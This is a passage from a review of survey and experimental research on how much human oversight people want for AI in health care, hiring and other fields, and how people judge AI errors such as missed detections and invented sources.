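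AI translation for patients had the most support, with 52% accepting it with human review, another 26% accepting it without review, and 12% wanting no AI. Solid majorities were also open to AI scheduling. About half or more accepted AI analysing scans and lab tests, or explaining the results, if a person reviewed its work. Support was lower for diagnosis, and few people wanted AI to diagnose on its own. Decisions on health insurance claims had the least support, with 46% wanting no AI and only 5% willing to let it decide alone. *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026) gives a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points for the full sample, so the gap between translation and claims is far too large to be due to chance.

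Pew Research Center's *Majority of Americans say they should be told* reports that the share of the same respondents who wanted a healthcare provider to tell them when it uses AI ranged from 56% for scheduling to 81% for diagnosis. Disclosure is a weaker demand than review, but support for it also increases from office work to medical decisions.

The Pew figures also show why the share of people choosing "human review" is a bad measure of oversight demand. That share is 52% for translation. For insurance claims it cannot exceed 49%, because 46% rejected AI and 5% would let it act alone. It was probably below 40%, since only 40% of White, 45% of Hispanic and 39% of Black respondents were open to AI having any role in claims. Americans want more oversight of claims than of translation, but many of them express this by refusing AI altogether, so ranking the tasks by the "human review" share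 would put them in the wrong order. An analysis has to count both the people who choose human review and those who reject AI, or use the whole scale.

The consequences of the AI's output seem to matter more than decision stage, at least when the tasks are this different. Most people are open to an AI that schedules appointments, even though that is carrying out an action, the last of the four stages. Reading a scan is information analysis, a much earlier stage, but support for it depends more on a person checking the result. If people simply wanted more oversight the later the AI acts, scheduling would meet more resistance than scan reading, so stage does not explain the order of the tasks. Stage could still matter a great deal within a single task, which these questions do not test.

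Insurance claims also differ from the other tasks because an insurer makes the decision. At least half of Pew's respondents had little or no confidence in how insurance companies handle AI in healthcare, compared with 25% for doctors. Some of the 46% who want no AI in claims may be thinking about who would own the system and what it would be for, so giving an insurance employee the final say might do little to reassure them.

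Other polls have found a similar spread within medicine. IT-Online reported that in a December 2022 Pew survey, 65% of Americans would want AI used to detect skin cancer, but 79% would not want a chatbot for mental-health support. *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare*, a May 2026 poll of 1,000 people by the survey firm Verasight, found that most adults would trust only a human provider to adjust their medicines or give emotional support. A single figure for "AI in medicine" therefore averages over tasks that most people accept and tasks that most people reject.

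Pew's results also complicate the Swiss trend. In June 2026, 60% of Americans said they would be uncomfortable if their provider relied on AI for their diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. *60% of Americans uncomfortable with AI in medical care*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes the same level of discomfort among 11,004 adults in December 2022. But the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to worsen patients' health rose from 29% to 45%, while adults over 65 became more hopeful.

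Respondents' characteristics can affect survey results about as much as the task does. In 2026, 86% of upper-income Americans were open to AI handling prescription refills, compared with 59% of those on lower incomes. Men were more comfortable than women with AI in their own diagnosis and treatment (36% and 24%), in line with the Swiss results. If two surveys cover different domains, differences between their samples could easily be mistaken for differences between the domains. The most trustworthy comparisons therefore ask the same people about several domains or assign people to domains at random.

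### Comparisons across more fields

Wheeler and colleagues took the first approach in their study of 45 tasks for AI agents, published in November 2026. Their 289 respondents were most willing to delegate in communication and travel, and least willing in mental health, physical health and professional work. Here too, the order of the domains does not match the order of the stages. Travel includes booking a trip, which requires the agent to act and spend money, while physical health includes suggesting possible diagnoses from symptoms, which is information analysis.

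In their own words, respondents often favoured what Wheeler and colleagues call bounded autonomy, in which the AI does much of the work but the person stays involved or keeps the final say. This suggests that people distinguish between carrying out a task and having authority over it, which a single question about "how much AI" would not capture. All the respondents had some experience with AI, and those who had used it for a given task wanted more automation of that task. The general public might therefore want more human involvement than this sample did.

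The broadest overview, *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, covers 251 publications from 2011 to 2025. Nearly 60% of them used ordinary surveys and only 12.4% used survey experiments. According to the review, people generally support AI where it appears to extend human abilities, as in medical diagnostics, and are sceptical where it appears to replace human judgement or threaten civil liberties, as in surveillance. This pattern doesn't separate the effect of the domain from the effect of the AI's role. It also seems to contradict earlier reviews cited by Baumann's team, which placed medicine among the fields where people accept AI least. The findings are compatible if the newer review mostly covers research on AI that helps doctors and the earlier reviews include research on AI that replaces them.

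A fair comparison of domains has to keep the AI's role the same in each. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) come closest to this in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*. They randomly assigned 777 people in the US to one of four scenarios about health insurance, hiring, prison sentences or mortgages. In every scenario, one company's system estimates a risk and another company uses the estimate. The risk of heart disease bears on the size of a premium, the risk of a bad hire on the chance of getting a job, the risk of reoffending on the length of a sentence, and the risk of default on the interest rate. The AI therefore does information analysis in all four.

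Participants rated the acceptability of human and automated decision-making, and significantly preferred human decisions in three of the four scenarios. They thus preferred humans even when the AI's formal task was only to produce a score. However, the question contrasted human decisions with automated ones, so participants may have imagined the AI making the decision even when it was described as only producing a score. The prison scenario also has a company determining sentences, which is a judge's job in the US, so some of the objections may have been to the company's role.

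Orbán and Stefkovics (2025), in *Trust in artificial intelligence*, randomly assigned 2,100 people in Hungary to read about decisions made either with human involvement or by an AI-based system. The decisions concerned medical diagnosis, hiring, transport and financial investment. People trusted the decisions with human involvement more, except in financial investment. A good understanding of AI, few worries about privacy and an open personality each reduced the loss of trust in the AI-based system's decisions.

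This evidence concerns a different interaction, between domain and the presence of a human, and the outcome is trust rather than oversight demand. It is still relevant because it suggests that adding a person raises public confidence more in some fields than in others. But a significant effect in three domains and not in a fourth does not by itself establish an interaction. The same caution applies to the three-out-of-four result of Bosri and colleagues, whose scenarios averaged fewer than 200 participants each.

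### Stakes, subjectivity and being treated as a type

Baumann's team traces two common explanations of domain differences to Castelo and colleagues (2019). The first is that people trust algorithms less for subjective tasks, and the second is that they accept them less when the stakes are higher. Araujo and colleagues (2020), whose work prompted the Swiss questions, added that who objects can also depend on the domain. Differences between men and women in how risky, useful and fair they found automated decisions varied from one field to another. A third explanation, which Wheeler and colleagues take from research on medical AI, is that people fear a machine will not account for their unique circumstances.

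The stakes of a decision help explain where people are most and least willing to accept AI. Swiss respondents were very reluctant to let AI make grave decisions such as freeing a prisoner or ending a therapy. At the other extreme, mistakes about fake news or a liability premium usually do less harm. In CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do*, Americans were comfortable with AI proofreading or searching online, and less so with AI diagnosing illness, doing their taxes or driving their taxis. Stakes are a weaker explanation for the cases between these extremes. Swiss respondents accepted AI more readily for diagnosis than for deciding who gets a job interview, even though a missed diagnosis can kill and a missed interview usually means losing one chance at one job. Americans in Pew's survey were likewise more open to AI in diagnosis than in insurance claims.

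Subjectivity explains the first of these exceptions, because choosing whom to interview is a subjective judgement, whereas a diagnosis is correct or incorrect. It also fits the Hungarian exception, because investments have a numerical result. But it doesn't explain three other results. Hungarians still trusted human involvement more in transport, where decisions are fairly objective. Americans resisted AI most in insurance claims, which depend on what a policy covers and so leave less room for personal judgement than many diagnoses do. The Swiss were readiest to let AI identify fake news, although deciding what counts as fake news can be very contentious.

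People's written responses directly support the explanation that they fear being treated as a type. Participants in the study by Bosri and colleagues valued human decision-makers for understanding context and weighing things that nobody can quantify, and the quotation in the paper's title is an objection to judging people by past patterns. This explanation also fits the tolerance for fake-news detection and translation, neither of which sorts people into categories. It fits insurance premiums less well, because setting a premium from someone's claims history means treating that person as a type, yet Swiss respondents minded this less than most of the other uses. Perhaps people expect insurers to group customers by risk, and object only where they expect individual attention. If so, the norms of the field matter too.

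Each explanation accounts for some cases the others miss, so a combination of them would fit nearly all the results. That fit would be weak evidence, because three or four properties can be combined in many ways to match only seven scenarios. Researchers can also too easily label a task high-stakes or subjective after seeing the answers. Baumann's team, for example, classed hiring as high-impact, although their scenario covers only the choice of interviewees. A stronger test would have respondents rate the stakes and subjectivity of each task themselves. Lubars and Tan did this for perceived risk, and their null result is stronger evidence against a simple version of the stakes explanation than the ordering of the Swiss scenarios is for it.

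People may also want to do a task themselves for reasons unrelated to mistakes. Respondents in the survey by Wheeler and colleagues wanted less automation when they thought it would make an activity less fulfilling. Concern about privacy varied considerably between tasks but was not associated with the wish for automation once the researchers accounted for other factors. A person who enjoys writing letters might reject a flawless AI letter-writer, and human review would not address that objection.

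If stakes explain part of the difference between domains, they could make stage matter more in some fields than in others, just as reversibility could. Moving from diagnosing a patient to ending a treatment adds a large risk for the patient, while moving from ranking CVs to choosing interviewees adds little risk if the employer would have followed the ranking anyway. None of these surveys tests this prediction, because none varies the stage within two fields while keeping the task the same.

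### What people picture when they answer

Survey respondents judge a system that they have to imagine. The Swiss questionnaire described each scenario in a sentence and gave no error rate for the AI or for the human it would replace. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have pictured quite different systems. If people assume that AI is accurate at spotting fake news but poor at judging prisoners, the gap between the two scenarios reflects beliefs about accuracy as much as views on who should decide. Better information could then close the gap without any change in people's values. (How people react to actual errors is a separate matter.)

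Such beliefs also go out of date. The introduction to the Swiss survey asked people to consider the AI of the time and its obvious further developments, and to ignore "unrealistic" systems that surpass human intelligence. Baumann's team suspects this wording may have discouraged respondents from voicing concerns about more advanced AI. A person's opinion of AI diagnosis in 2023 is weak evidence of what they would want from a 2026 model.

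Many respondents also have little experience of what they are judging. In Verasight's poll, 56% had not used AI tools for health in the past three months, and 84% had never told an AI tool about a mental-health concern. Their answers are still legitimate preferences, particularly about decisions that others will make about them, but may not predict their behaviour well. For example, a patient who rejects AI involvement in a survey might accept it to avoid a long wait, and a patient who welcomes AI with human review in principle might object on learning that the reviewer spends ten seconds on each case.

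## Experiments that change the stage at which AI acts

Most surveys that compare fields also change what the AI does from one field to the next. An experiment can avoid this by staying within one field and varying only the AI's role. Wang and colleagues did this for hiring in their conjoint experiment with 1,919 job seekers in the US. Each respondent saw eight pairs of hiring systems and chose which system in each pair they would rather be evaluated by, so they answered as decision subjects.

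The researchers independently randomised six attributes of each system. The first was who decides: the AI alone, a human after the AI has screened the applicants, or a human with suggestions from the AI. The second was the error rate, the share of qualified applicants whom the system wrongly rejects (10%, 20% or 30%). The other four were either present or absent: an explanation, a human evaluation on request from the start, a human re-examination after a rejection, and an independent bias audit.

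| Change to the system | Effect on the chance that respondents chose it |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +28.7 points |
| AI screens and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +25.7 points |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +28.5 points |
| A human re-examines rejections on appeal | +15.6 points |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | +12.9 points |
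| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | +12.8 points |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | +6.8 points |

Respondents valued having a human make the decision about as much as cutting wrongful rejections by two-thirds. Three-quarters of them said an AI had evaluated them before, and this group preferred a human nearly as strongly as the others did (26.9 points against 28.2).

The three divisions of authority give the AI a growing share of decision selection. When it suggests, a human can look at every application. When it screens, it rejects some applicants and a human chooses among the rest. When it decides alone, it makes the whole selection. Among respondents, a system lost 3.0 points when it moved from suggesting to screening, and another 25.7 when it moved from screening to deciding alone.

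The first of these differences is surprisingly small. No person reviews the applicants whom the AI screens out, so for them the system is effectively fully automated. Perhaps respondents expected to pass the screen. The wording may also have reduced the difference, because both screening labels ended in "human decides" and neither made clear that no human would read the rejected applications. The difference might have been larger if the labels had made this explicit.

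### Correcting errors or fair treatment

Procedural justice is the perceived fairness of how someone reaches a decision, as distinct from the fairness of the result. Wang and colleagues draw on two older explanations of why people care about it. Thibaut and Walker (1975) argued that people value a hearing or an appeal because it gives them control over the outcome, letting them prevent or reverse a mistake. Lind and Tyler (1988) argued that people also read a procedure as a sign of their standing and how much they are respected. In support of the second explanation, Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) found that letting people give their views made a decision seem fairer even when it was too late to change it.

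If people want human review only to correct errors, they should want it more when there are more errors. Suppose appeals overturn half of all wrongful rejections. The right to appeal would then save 5 of every 100 qualified applicants from wrongful rejection at a 10% error rate, and 15 at a 30% error rate. In this experiment, each percentage point cut from the error rate raised a system's chance of selection by about 1.4 points. Adding a right to appeal should therefore raise that chance by about 7 points at the lower error rate and 21 at the higher one.

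Its actual value changed by 0.1 points over that range, within the 5-point equivalence bound. Changes in the value of the bias audit and of a human evaluation on request also stayed within the bound.

The size of the effect, like its steadiness, is hard to explain by error correction. At the 10% error rate, the right to appeal was worth 15.0 points. Eliminating the remaining errors would be worth only about 14 points, if errors below 10% matter as much to applicants as errors above it. An appeal can't correct more errors than there are, so applicants who believed the stated error rate must also have valued the right to appeal for some other reason.

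Human involvement added 28.5 points when the AI's error rate was 10%, 28.9 at 20% and 23.9 at 30%. The effect fell by 4.6 points between the lowest and highest error rates, whereas the error-correction explanation predicts a rise. The confidence interval for this drop extends beyond the equivalence bound, so Wang's team could not call it negligible. But the drop was not distinguishable from zero in log-odds, and they do not conclude that people care less about human involvement when the AI errs more often.

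The profiles also did not specify whether the error rate applied to the whole process or to the AI alone. If respondents took it as the rate for the whole process, it already accounted for any mistakes the human would catch, so they must have preferred a human for other reasons. If they took it as the rate for the AI alone, they should have valued a human who catches mistakes more at 30% than at 10%. Neither reading fits the idea that people want a human only to correct errors.

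The small preference for suggestions over screening also seems to support this conclusion. A human can accept someone the AI would reject only when the AI makes suggestions, so this preference should grow with the number of wrongful rejections. An exploratory comparison found no clear increase, with a change of 0.5 points and a confidence interval from −2.6 to 3.6.

This is good evidence against a simple error-correction account, but weaker evidence that people value procedure for its own sake. Wang and colleagues point out that applicants may doubt whether appeals work in a system that makes many errors, which would offset the greater need for them. Applicants may also take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is better than its stated error rate. Self-interest could also explain the result, since an appeal gives a second chance to everyone who is rejected, including people the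 system was right to reject. That benefit does not depend on the share of qualified applicants who are rejected.

Fair procedures may also matter most to people whose own outcome is bad. Wang and colleagues cite a review by Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) that found this pattern. The job seekers in the conjoint experiment read about error rates but never received a rejection.

Applicants still valued the right to appeal when a human was involved in the decision. Its effect was 2.5 percentage points larger than when the AI decided alone, although this difference was not significant in log-odds. The option of a human evaluation from the start had the same effect in both cases. Applicants therefore seem to want a person involved in the decision and a person to turn to afterwards, and a question about "human oversight" in general would not distinguish between the two.

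The choices were hypothetical, and respondents could not reject both systems. They came from the online panel Prolific and do not represent all US job seekers. The profiles listed no drawbacks for the features, although a real appeal takes time and may fail. The profiles also did not specify how well any feature worked, so some respondents may have pictured a careful recruiter and others someone who approves decisions without checking them.

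The human's role probably matters too. Wang and colleagues contrast their result with a lending experiment by Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in which adding a human supervisor did not affect how fair people thought the decision was. They suggest the results differed because the human in their own study made the decision, while the human in the lending study only supervised. But the experiments also differ in field and in what they measured, so comparing them cannot show whether a human matters more in hiring than in lending.

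### A suggested diagnosis and the doctor's own judgement

In medicine, the AI's contribution can vary while a doctor makes every final decision. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) reports two vignette experiments on this in Germany. Participants imagined being the patient in four eye consultations: a screening for diabetic eye disease, an emergency with a detached retina, a prediction of health risks from a retinal image, and a glaucoma follow-up. Each participant read about only one kind of AI support across the four consultations.

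The first experiment, with 489 people, had three versions. The doctor used no AI, "descriptive" AI that highlighted features in the images, or "diagnostic" AI that also suggested a preliminary diagnosis. Both kinds of AI perform information analysis, but suggesting a diagnosis comes close to recommending a choice.

On a seven-point scale, trust in the medical decisions averaged 5.28 without AI, 5.37 with descriptive AI and 5.00 with diagnostic AI. The drop with diagnostic AI was statistically significant, unlike the small difference between descriptive AI and no AI. Participants also thought a provider that used diagnostic AI was less trustworthy and more likely to overlook their individual circumstances. They were about equally willing to follow the medical advice in all three versions, perhaps because every consultation ended with a worrying finding that called for action.

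Many participants wrote that they feared doctors would rely on the AI too much. Several suggested that the doctor should form a diagnosis before looking at the AI's output. The second experiment, with 570 people, tested this idea. Some participants read that the doctor looked at the AI's output alongside the retinal images, and others that the doctor assessed the images first. Average trust in the decisions was as follows.

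| When the doctor sees the AI's output | AI highlights features | AI also suggests a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Alongside the images | 5.51 | 4.87 |
| After forming an independent view | 5.54 | 5.35 |

The suggested diagnosis lowered trust by 0.64 points when the doctor saw it from the start, but by only 0.19 points when the doctor had already made an assessment. The smaller drop was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two drops was. Timing made no difference to trust when the AI only highlighted features. People therefore seem to object more to an AI that might do the doctor's thinking than to one that can diagnose. Trust without any AI was 5.17, so an AI that only highlighted features raised trust regardless of timing.

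This interaction is between two aspects of the AI's role within one field, not between stage and domain. But the researchers also checked whether the effects differed between the four consultations, which varied in urgency and setting, and detected no difference. This is mild evidence that reactions to the AI's role are stable within eye medicine, though the consultations differed in several ways at once and the researchers did not test for equivalence.

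The participants were mostly employees studying part-time, about 25 years old on average, and around 70% were women. Older eye patients may react differently. In the versions where the doctor went first, the doctor also told the patient the result of that first assessment. The extra trust may therefore come partly from hearing a human opinion, and a doctor who silently made up their mind before checking the AI might not earn it. Schaffernak and colleagues measured trust rather than oversight demand, although their participants' suggestion that doctors should judge first is a demand for a particular kind of oversight. (Whether this order also helps doctors catch the AI's mistakes is a separate question.)

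### Who has the last word

In hiring and promotion, people appear to find the opposite order fairer. In *Who should be first?*, Jiang, Qin and colleagues (2023) asked 134 employees in the US to read about a company with two rounds of job interviews. In one version, an AI interviewer decided who passed the first round and human managers then decided who got an offer. In the other, the roles were reversed. Participants rated the AI-first process as fairer, at 3.28 against 2.80 on a five-point scale, a difference of half a standard deviation. A second experiment, about promotions and with 183 employees in China, gave a similar result (3.55 against 3.06).

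*Who Leads the Dance?* (Ling, Shao and Cai, 2026) found the same preference in three more experiments, on financial investment, consumer recommendations and promotion. People thought it was fairer, and were more satisfied, when the AI acted before the human. The preference was stronger when the outcome was unfavourable, which fits the idea that procedure matters most to people who get a bad outcome.

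These results are consistent with the German ones. In a two-round selection, whoever goes second makes the final choice, so putting the human first gives that choice to the AI. The eye doctors made the final decision in either order, and going first only added an independent judgement at the start. In all these experiments, people preferred the process in which a human made the final decision. Where a human did so in either order, people also preferred that the human first judge the case without seeing the AI's diagnosis. A rule about who should go first would therefore have different effects in a clinic and in a hiring process.

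Jiang and colleagues explain the preference by how well the AI's power matches its ability. They argue that people think the second decision-maker has more power over the candidate's future, and doubt that an AI is able enough to hold that power. Participants did rate the match as poorer when the AI went last. But in the first experiment, these ratings correlated so closely with ratings of fairness (0.85) that the two questions may have measured much the same attitude.

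Their second experiment gives better support because it also varied the AI's ability. Some participants read that it could recognise candidates' abilities and rarely missed relevant information, while others read that it judged only a few aspects and might miss things. The order clearly affected the perceived match for the weak AI but not for the able one. Ling and colleagues likewise found a stronger preference for a human in the final position when the AI seemed less capable.

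This is hard to reconcile with the job-seeker experiment, in which participants valued a human no more when the system made more mistakes. The difference may be partly due to what participants learned about the AI. An error rate of 30% shows how often the system is wrong but not why. Jiang's participants read that the weak AI could not fully recognise people's personal qualities, which is a reason to want a human judge in particular. If so, people want a human to compensate for specific things an AI can't do, more than for inaccuracy in general. The results may also conflict because Wang and colleagues compared a human with no human, while Jiang and colleagues compared two positions for the human. Jiang's second experiment also had only about 46 people in each of its four groups, so its evidence for an interaction is limited.

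### Doctors who decide and doctors who are present

Two larger medical experiments compare how much people want a human involved with how much they want an accurate AI. In *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care* (Kühne, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2025), 3,030 people from a random sample of Germany's population read about an AI in a municipal hospital. Each person judged one case about diagnosis and one about treatment planning. The AI either worked with doctors, who made the decisions, or decided by itself and told the patients. The cases also varied in the AI's costs, its error rate compared with doctors, and whether doctors could trace and monitor its work.

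For diagnosis, letting the AI decide by itself lowered support by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale. Compared with an AI that made as many mistakes as doctors, one that made more received 0.78 points less support, and one that made fewer received 0.70 points more. The researchers class who decides as a minor factor because it explained at most 1.3% of the variation in answers, against up to 10.5% for accuracy.

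That figure understates the wish for human oversight because it leaves out monitoring, which is also a form of oversight. An AI that doctors could neither trace nor monitor scored 0.86 points lower than one they could trace and constantly monitor, a difference twice the effect of who decides. The wording always combined tracing with monitoring, so the effect of each alone is unknown.

Diagnosis and treatment planning correspond roughly to information analysis and decision selection, so this experiment also compares stages within one field. Average opposition was 4.3 for diagnosis and 4.4 for treatment. The effects of the AI's attributes, including who decides, were also very similar in both settings, although Kühne's team compared separate models and did not test the difference directly. The Swiss respondents, by contrast, distinguished sharply between diagnosing patients and ending their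 therapy. Planning a treatment and withdrawing one are both decisions about care, so the severity of the decision explains the Swiss gap better than its stage.

In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues ran a conjoint experiment in which 3,000 US adults chose between pairs of clinic visits for a rash. An AI always made the initial diagnosis from a photograph. The visits differed in six attributes, including whether a clinician was present and how well the AI performed.

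Respondents were 18.4 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if a clinician was present. Approval by the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices in the US, and certification by the Mayo Clinic each added 11.1 points, and certification by the local hospital added 7.8. The AI's performance had the largest effect. Compared with an AI that was worse than a general practitioner, one that matched a general practitioner added 19.1 points, about as much as a clinician's presence. One that matched a specialist added 24.8 points, and one that beat a specialist added 32.5.

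Bracic and colleagues intended the clinician to stand for a human who oversees the AI. But the profiles specified only that a clinician was present during the visit, not that the clinician would check the diagnosis or could overrule it. Some respondents may have wanted a reviewer, and others someone to talk to. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, a survey experiment that mentioned oversight explicitly, also found a positive effect. Telling people that a health professional oversees an AI device raised the odds that they intended to use it by 47%, compared with 59% for high rather than low performance and 73% for regulatory approval. Mentioning oversight also made them less likely to want a second opinion.

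### Stage compared with having any human at all

The experiments use different scales, but they make two kinds of comparison. In one kind, the AI's role grows while a human still makes the final decision. In the other, the human no longer makes that decision or is not involved at all.

| Experiment | AI does more, but a human still decides | Human loses the final decision or is absent |
|---|---|---|
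| Wang and colleagues, choice of hiring system | −3.0 points (suggesting to screening) | −25.7 points (screening to AI alone) |
| Schaffernak and colleagues, trust from 1 to 7 | −0.64 or −0.19, depending on timing | Not tested |
| Jiang and colleagues, fairness from 1 to 5 | Not tested | −0.48 in hiring, −0.49 in promotion |
| Kühne and colleagues, support from 1 to 7 | Not tested | −0.41 for diagnosis |
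| Bracic and colleagues, choice of clinic visit | Not tested | −18.4 points (no clinician present) |

Only the job-seeker experiment measures both the effect of changing the AI's role and the effect of having a human involved on the same scale. The difference between suggesting and screening is about a ninth of the average effect of having a human at all (27.2 points). The eye consultations show that a larger role for the AI can matter more than this even when a doctor decides, but they include no case without a doctor, so the same ratio can't be calculated for medicine.

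The one-to-nine ratio would be misleading as a general measure of how little stage matters, because Wang's design changes two things at once. When the AI decides alone, it makes the final choice and no human is involved. Jiang's experiments keep a human in both versions and change only who makes the final choice. Giving that choice to the AI lowered perceived fairness by at least half a standard deviation. Part of the apparent preference for having any human involved may therefore be a preference for having a human at the last stage. Adding a fourth kind of system to the job-seeker experiment, in which a human screens and the AI decides, would separate the two.

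The higher value for a human in hiring (27.2 points) than for a clinician (18.4) does not establish that people care more about human involvement in hiring. For job seekers, the human made the decision, whereas the clinician was only present. The other attributes also differed, and an attribute's value in a forced choice depends on what it competes with. Any of these differences could explain the gap of nearly nine points, even if the field had no effect.

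## How people judge AI failures in different settings

Job seekers did not value a human decision more when an AI wrongly rejected 30% of qualified applicants than when it wrongly rejected 10%. But an error rate does not measure how serious people consider each error. An AI failure is an output or action that is wrong, harmful or contrary to what the user or the affected person could expect, from a wrong booking time to a deleted database. If people expect worse failures in some fields or at some decision stages, that could explain part of the variation in demand for oversight.

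### Four judgements about one failure

When a hospital program misses a bleed on a head scan, people can judge how serious the failure is, how easy it is to notice, who is to blame and what should change. Researchers often combine these judgements into a single score for trust or severity, but each could lead to a different demand for review.

Someone who thinks the failure is serious has reason to want a doctor to check the output before anyone acts on it, because a later correction may come too late. Who should check depends partly on who can notice the failure. People who can check an output themselves may need only a way to undo it, but a patient who can't read a scan depends on someone who can. If even doctors would struggle to see the bleed, adding another doctor may not help, and the patient might reasonably prefer better testing of the program.

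Blaming someone for an AI failure can lead people to want remedies other than human review. People who blame the developer may want regulation or compensation, and people who blame a careless doctor may want better training. But those who think a machine can't be responsible for anything may want a named person in charge, even if that person rarely catches an error. People who agree that a failure was grave may also want different changes. One might add a reviewer, another might restrict what the program can do, and a third might stop using it.

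### Algorithm aversion and the perfect automation schema

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described and named algorithm aversion in 2015. As Anthis, Cha and colleagues summarise it in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), people stop using fairly simple algorithms after seeing even minor mistakes, and punish algorithms more harshly than they would a human adviser. Other researchers have instead found that people favour algorithms over human judgement. Aversion also need not raise demand for oversight, since someone who abandons a tool has no output left to review.

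An older explanation for this harshness, the perfect automation schema, is that people expect machines to work perfectly but know that humans make mistakes, so a single error damages a machine's reputation more. The schema predicts that people trust a machine more than a person at first, but less once each has made a mistake. Early support came mainly from visual detection tasks, in which people look for a target in an image with help from an automated aid or another person.

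Psychologists tested whether the schema extends to AI in three online experiments in 2020 and 2021, with 823 participants in the final samples. The tasks were deciding on loans, estimating the share of suspicious tissue in simulated X-rays, and estimating the reactivity of containers at a chemical plant. In each experiment, participants made ten decisions with recommendations from an AI, a conventional decision support system or an experienced colleague. For half of the participants, the seventh recommendation was obviously wrong, such as a full loan for someone with no job and large debts.

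The schema did not hold in any of the three tasks. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants trusted the colleague more than the AI for loans (85 against 76), X-rays (83 against 66) and the plant (79 against 67). The error did not reduce trust in the AI more than in the colleague. One reason may be that this colleague was an expert, whereas earlier experiments compared machines with ordinary people.

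The error significantly lowered trust in the adviser, human or machine, for X-rays and the plant but not for loans. A direct test of the interaction between error and domain was also significant (p = 0.04). This is one of the few tests of whether a failure has different effects in different domains, but the interaction explained less than 1% of the variation. Each domain also had only one task, and the loan task used words while the others used images, so the difference may not be due to the domain itself. The adviser only made recommendations in all three experiments, so they did not test whether decision stage matters.

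When participants imagined being judged themselves, their preference for humans disappeared. For loans, their willingness to be assessed exclusively by an AI averaged 3.7 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.8 for a human. This seems to conflict with the job seekers' strong preference for a human, but the question did not offer assessment by a person and an AI together. All the averages were below the midpoint of 4, so participants were reluctant to be assessed by either one alone.

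Anthis and colleagues tested a related idea with generative AI. If people expect machines to be competent, an error on an easy task should surprise them more than an error on a hard one. The researchers showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. They paid a randomly drawn price if their bid was at least that high, which gave them a reason to bid what a try was worth to them.

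Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Errors on easy diagrams lowered bids by about 1 cent more than errors on hard ones, a difference that was not significant. However, the data would also fit a difference of roughly 3 cents, as large as the effect of two extra errors, so they don't show that difficulty has no effect. Errors on easy diagrams did significantly lower participants' expectations of how useful AI would be to them. People may think less of a tool that fails at something simple but still use it about as much. The experiment by Anthis and colleagues had no human adviser for comparison, so it doesn't show whether people judge machines more harshly than humans.

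### Misses and false alarms on the railway

A detection system can fail by missing something or by raising a false alarm. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, compared the two kinds of error in three experiments in Germany, each with 33 people. Participants saw 48 sequences of ten images taken near railway tracks, in which red highlights marked the people an AI had supposedly detected. Müller had placed the highlights by hand to control which errors appeared. Participants rated how well the AI had done on a scale from 0 to 100.

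In the first experiment, the AI scored 95 when its detection was flawless, 66 when it missed people who were relatively hard to see, and 54 when it missed people in plain sight. Participants made some allowance for difficulty, but most of the drop came from missing anyone at all. This is consistent with people holding machines to a high standard, although Müller did not test whether participants would have judged a human lookout less harshly.

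The second experiment replaced the obvious misses with false alarms, such as a highlighted safety vest with nobody in it. False alarms scored 79 on average and misses 65. These averages are misleading because many of the missed people were in the train's path, while nearly all the false alarms were beside it. The gap is smaller among errors outside the path.

| Position of the missed person or wrongly highlighted object | Miss | False alarm |
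|---|---|---|
| In the train's path, closer than 40 m | 38 | Too few cases |
| In the path, 40 to 80 m away | 53 | Too few cases |
| In the path, farther than 80 m | 57 | Too few cases |
| Outside the path, closer than 40 m | 69 | 78 |
| Outside the path, 40 to 80 m away | 78 | 79 |
| Outside the path, farther than 80 m | 80 | 82 |

Position affected scores more than any other factor in the experiments, even though the instructions said that the AI could only detect people and could not assess danger. Participants were therefore judging the possible consequences of an error as well as how well the AI did its task. Within one field and one decision stage (information analysis), the same technical failure scored from 38 to 80 depending on who might get hurt. If a survey asks about "errors" without describing their consequences, respondents have to imagine the consequences themselves.

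On a railway, a false alarm may only cause unnecessary braking, whereas a miss can kill someone. But a false alarm that labels a prisoner as dangerous may keep them in prison for months longer. The error people fear most may therefore vary by domain, but a study would have to compare both errors in several domains to show this.

In the third experiment, adding a false alarm to a miss lowered the rating from 72 to 65. In the second, a false alarm alone had lowered it by about 16 points, so a further error seems to matter less once an AI has already failed. Müller also found that people rated a whole sequence more harshly than its individual images. Sequences with hard-to-see misses scored 66 as a whole, but their ten images averaged 75. A reviewer who judges outputs one at a time might similarly be more lenient than someone who looks at the system's whole record.

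### Bias, invented sources and wrong facts

Chatbot errors differ in kind as well as in consequences. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, showed 162 people three conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user called Alice. In one, the chatbot suggested that Alice, who likes solving problems, go into nursing or teaching, and she asked whether it would have said the same to a boy. In another, it cited an article that did not exist. In the third, it gave the wrong time for a reservation, apparently because it mixed up time zones.

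The researchers measured severity by averaging answers to two statements, about being angry and about not using the chatbot again. On a seven-point scale, severity averaged 3.7 for the invented source, 3.4 for the wrong time and 3.3 for the biased advice, and these differences were not significant. But participants were significantly more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the wrong time than after either of the other errors. Trust is arguably more relevant to oversight than severity, because people who doubt an answer have a reason to check it.

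Participants also disagreed about the biased advice, which the average rating does not show. In written comments, 40% described the advice as a minor error and 19% as a major one. One participant thought Alice was being too sensitive, while another called the advice blatant sexism. Two groups with the same average severity rating could therefore differ widely in how many people would insist on human review.

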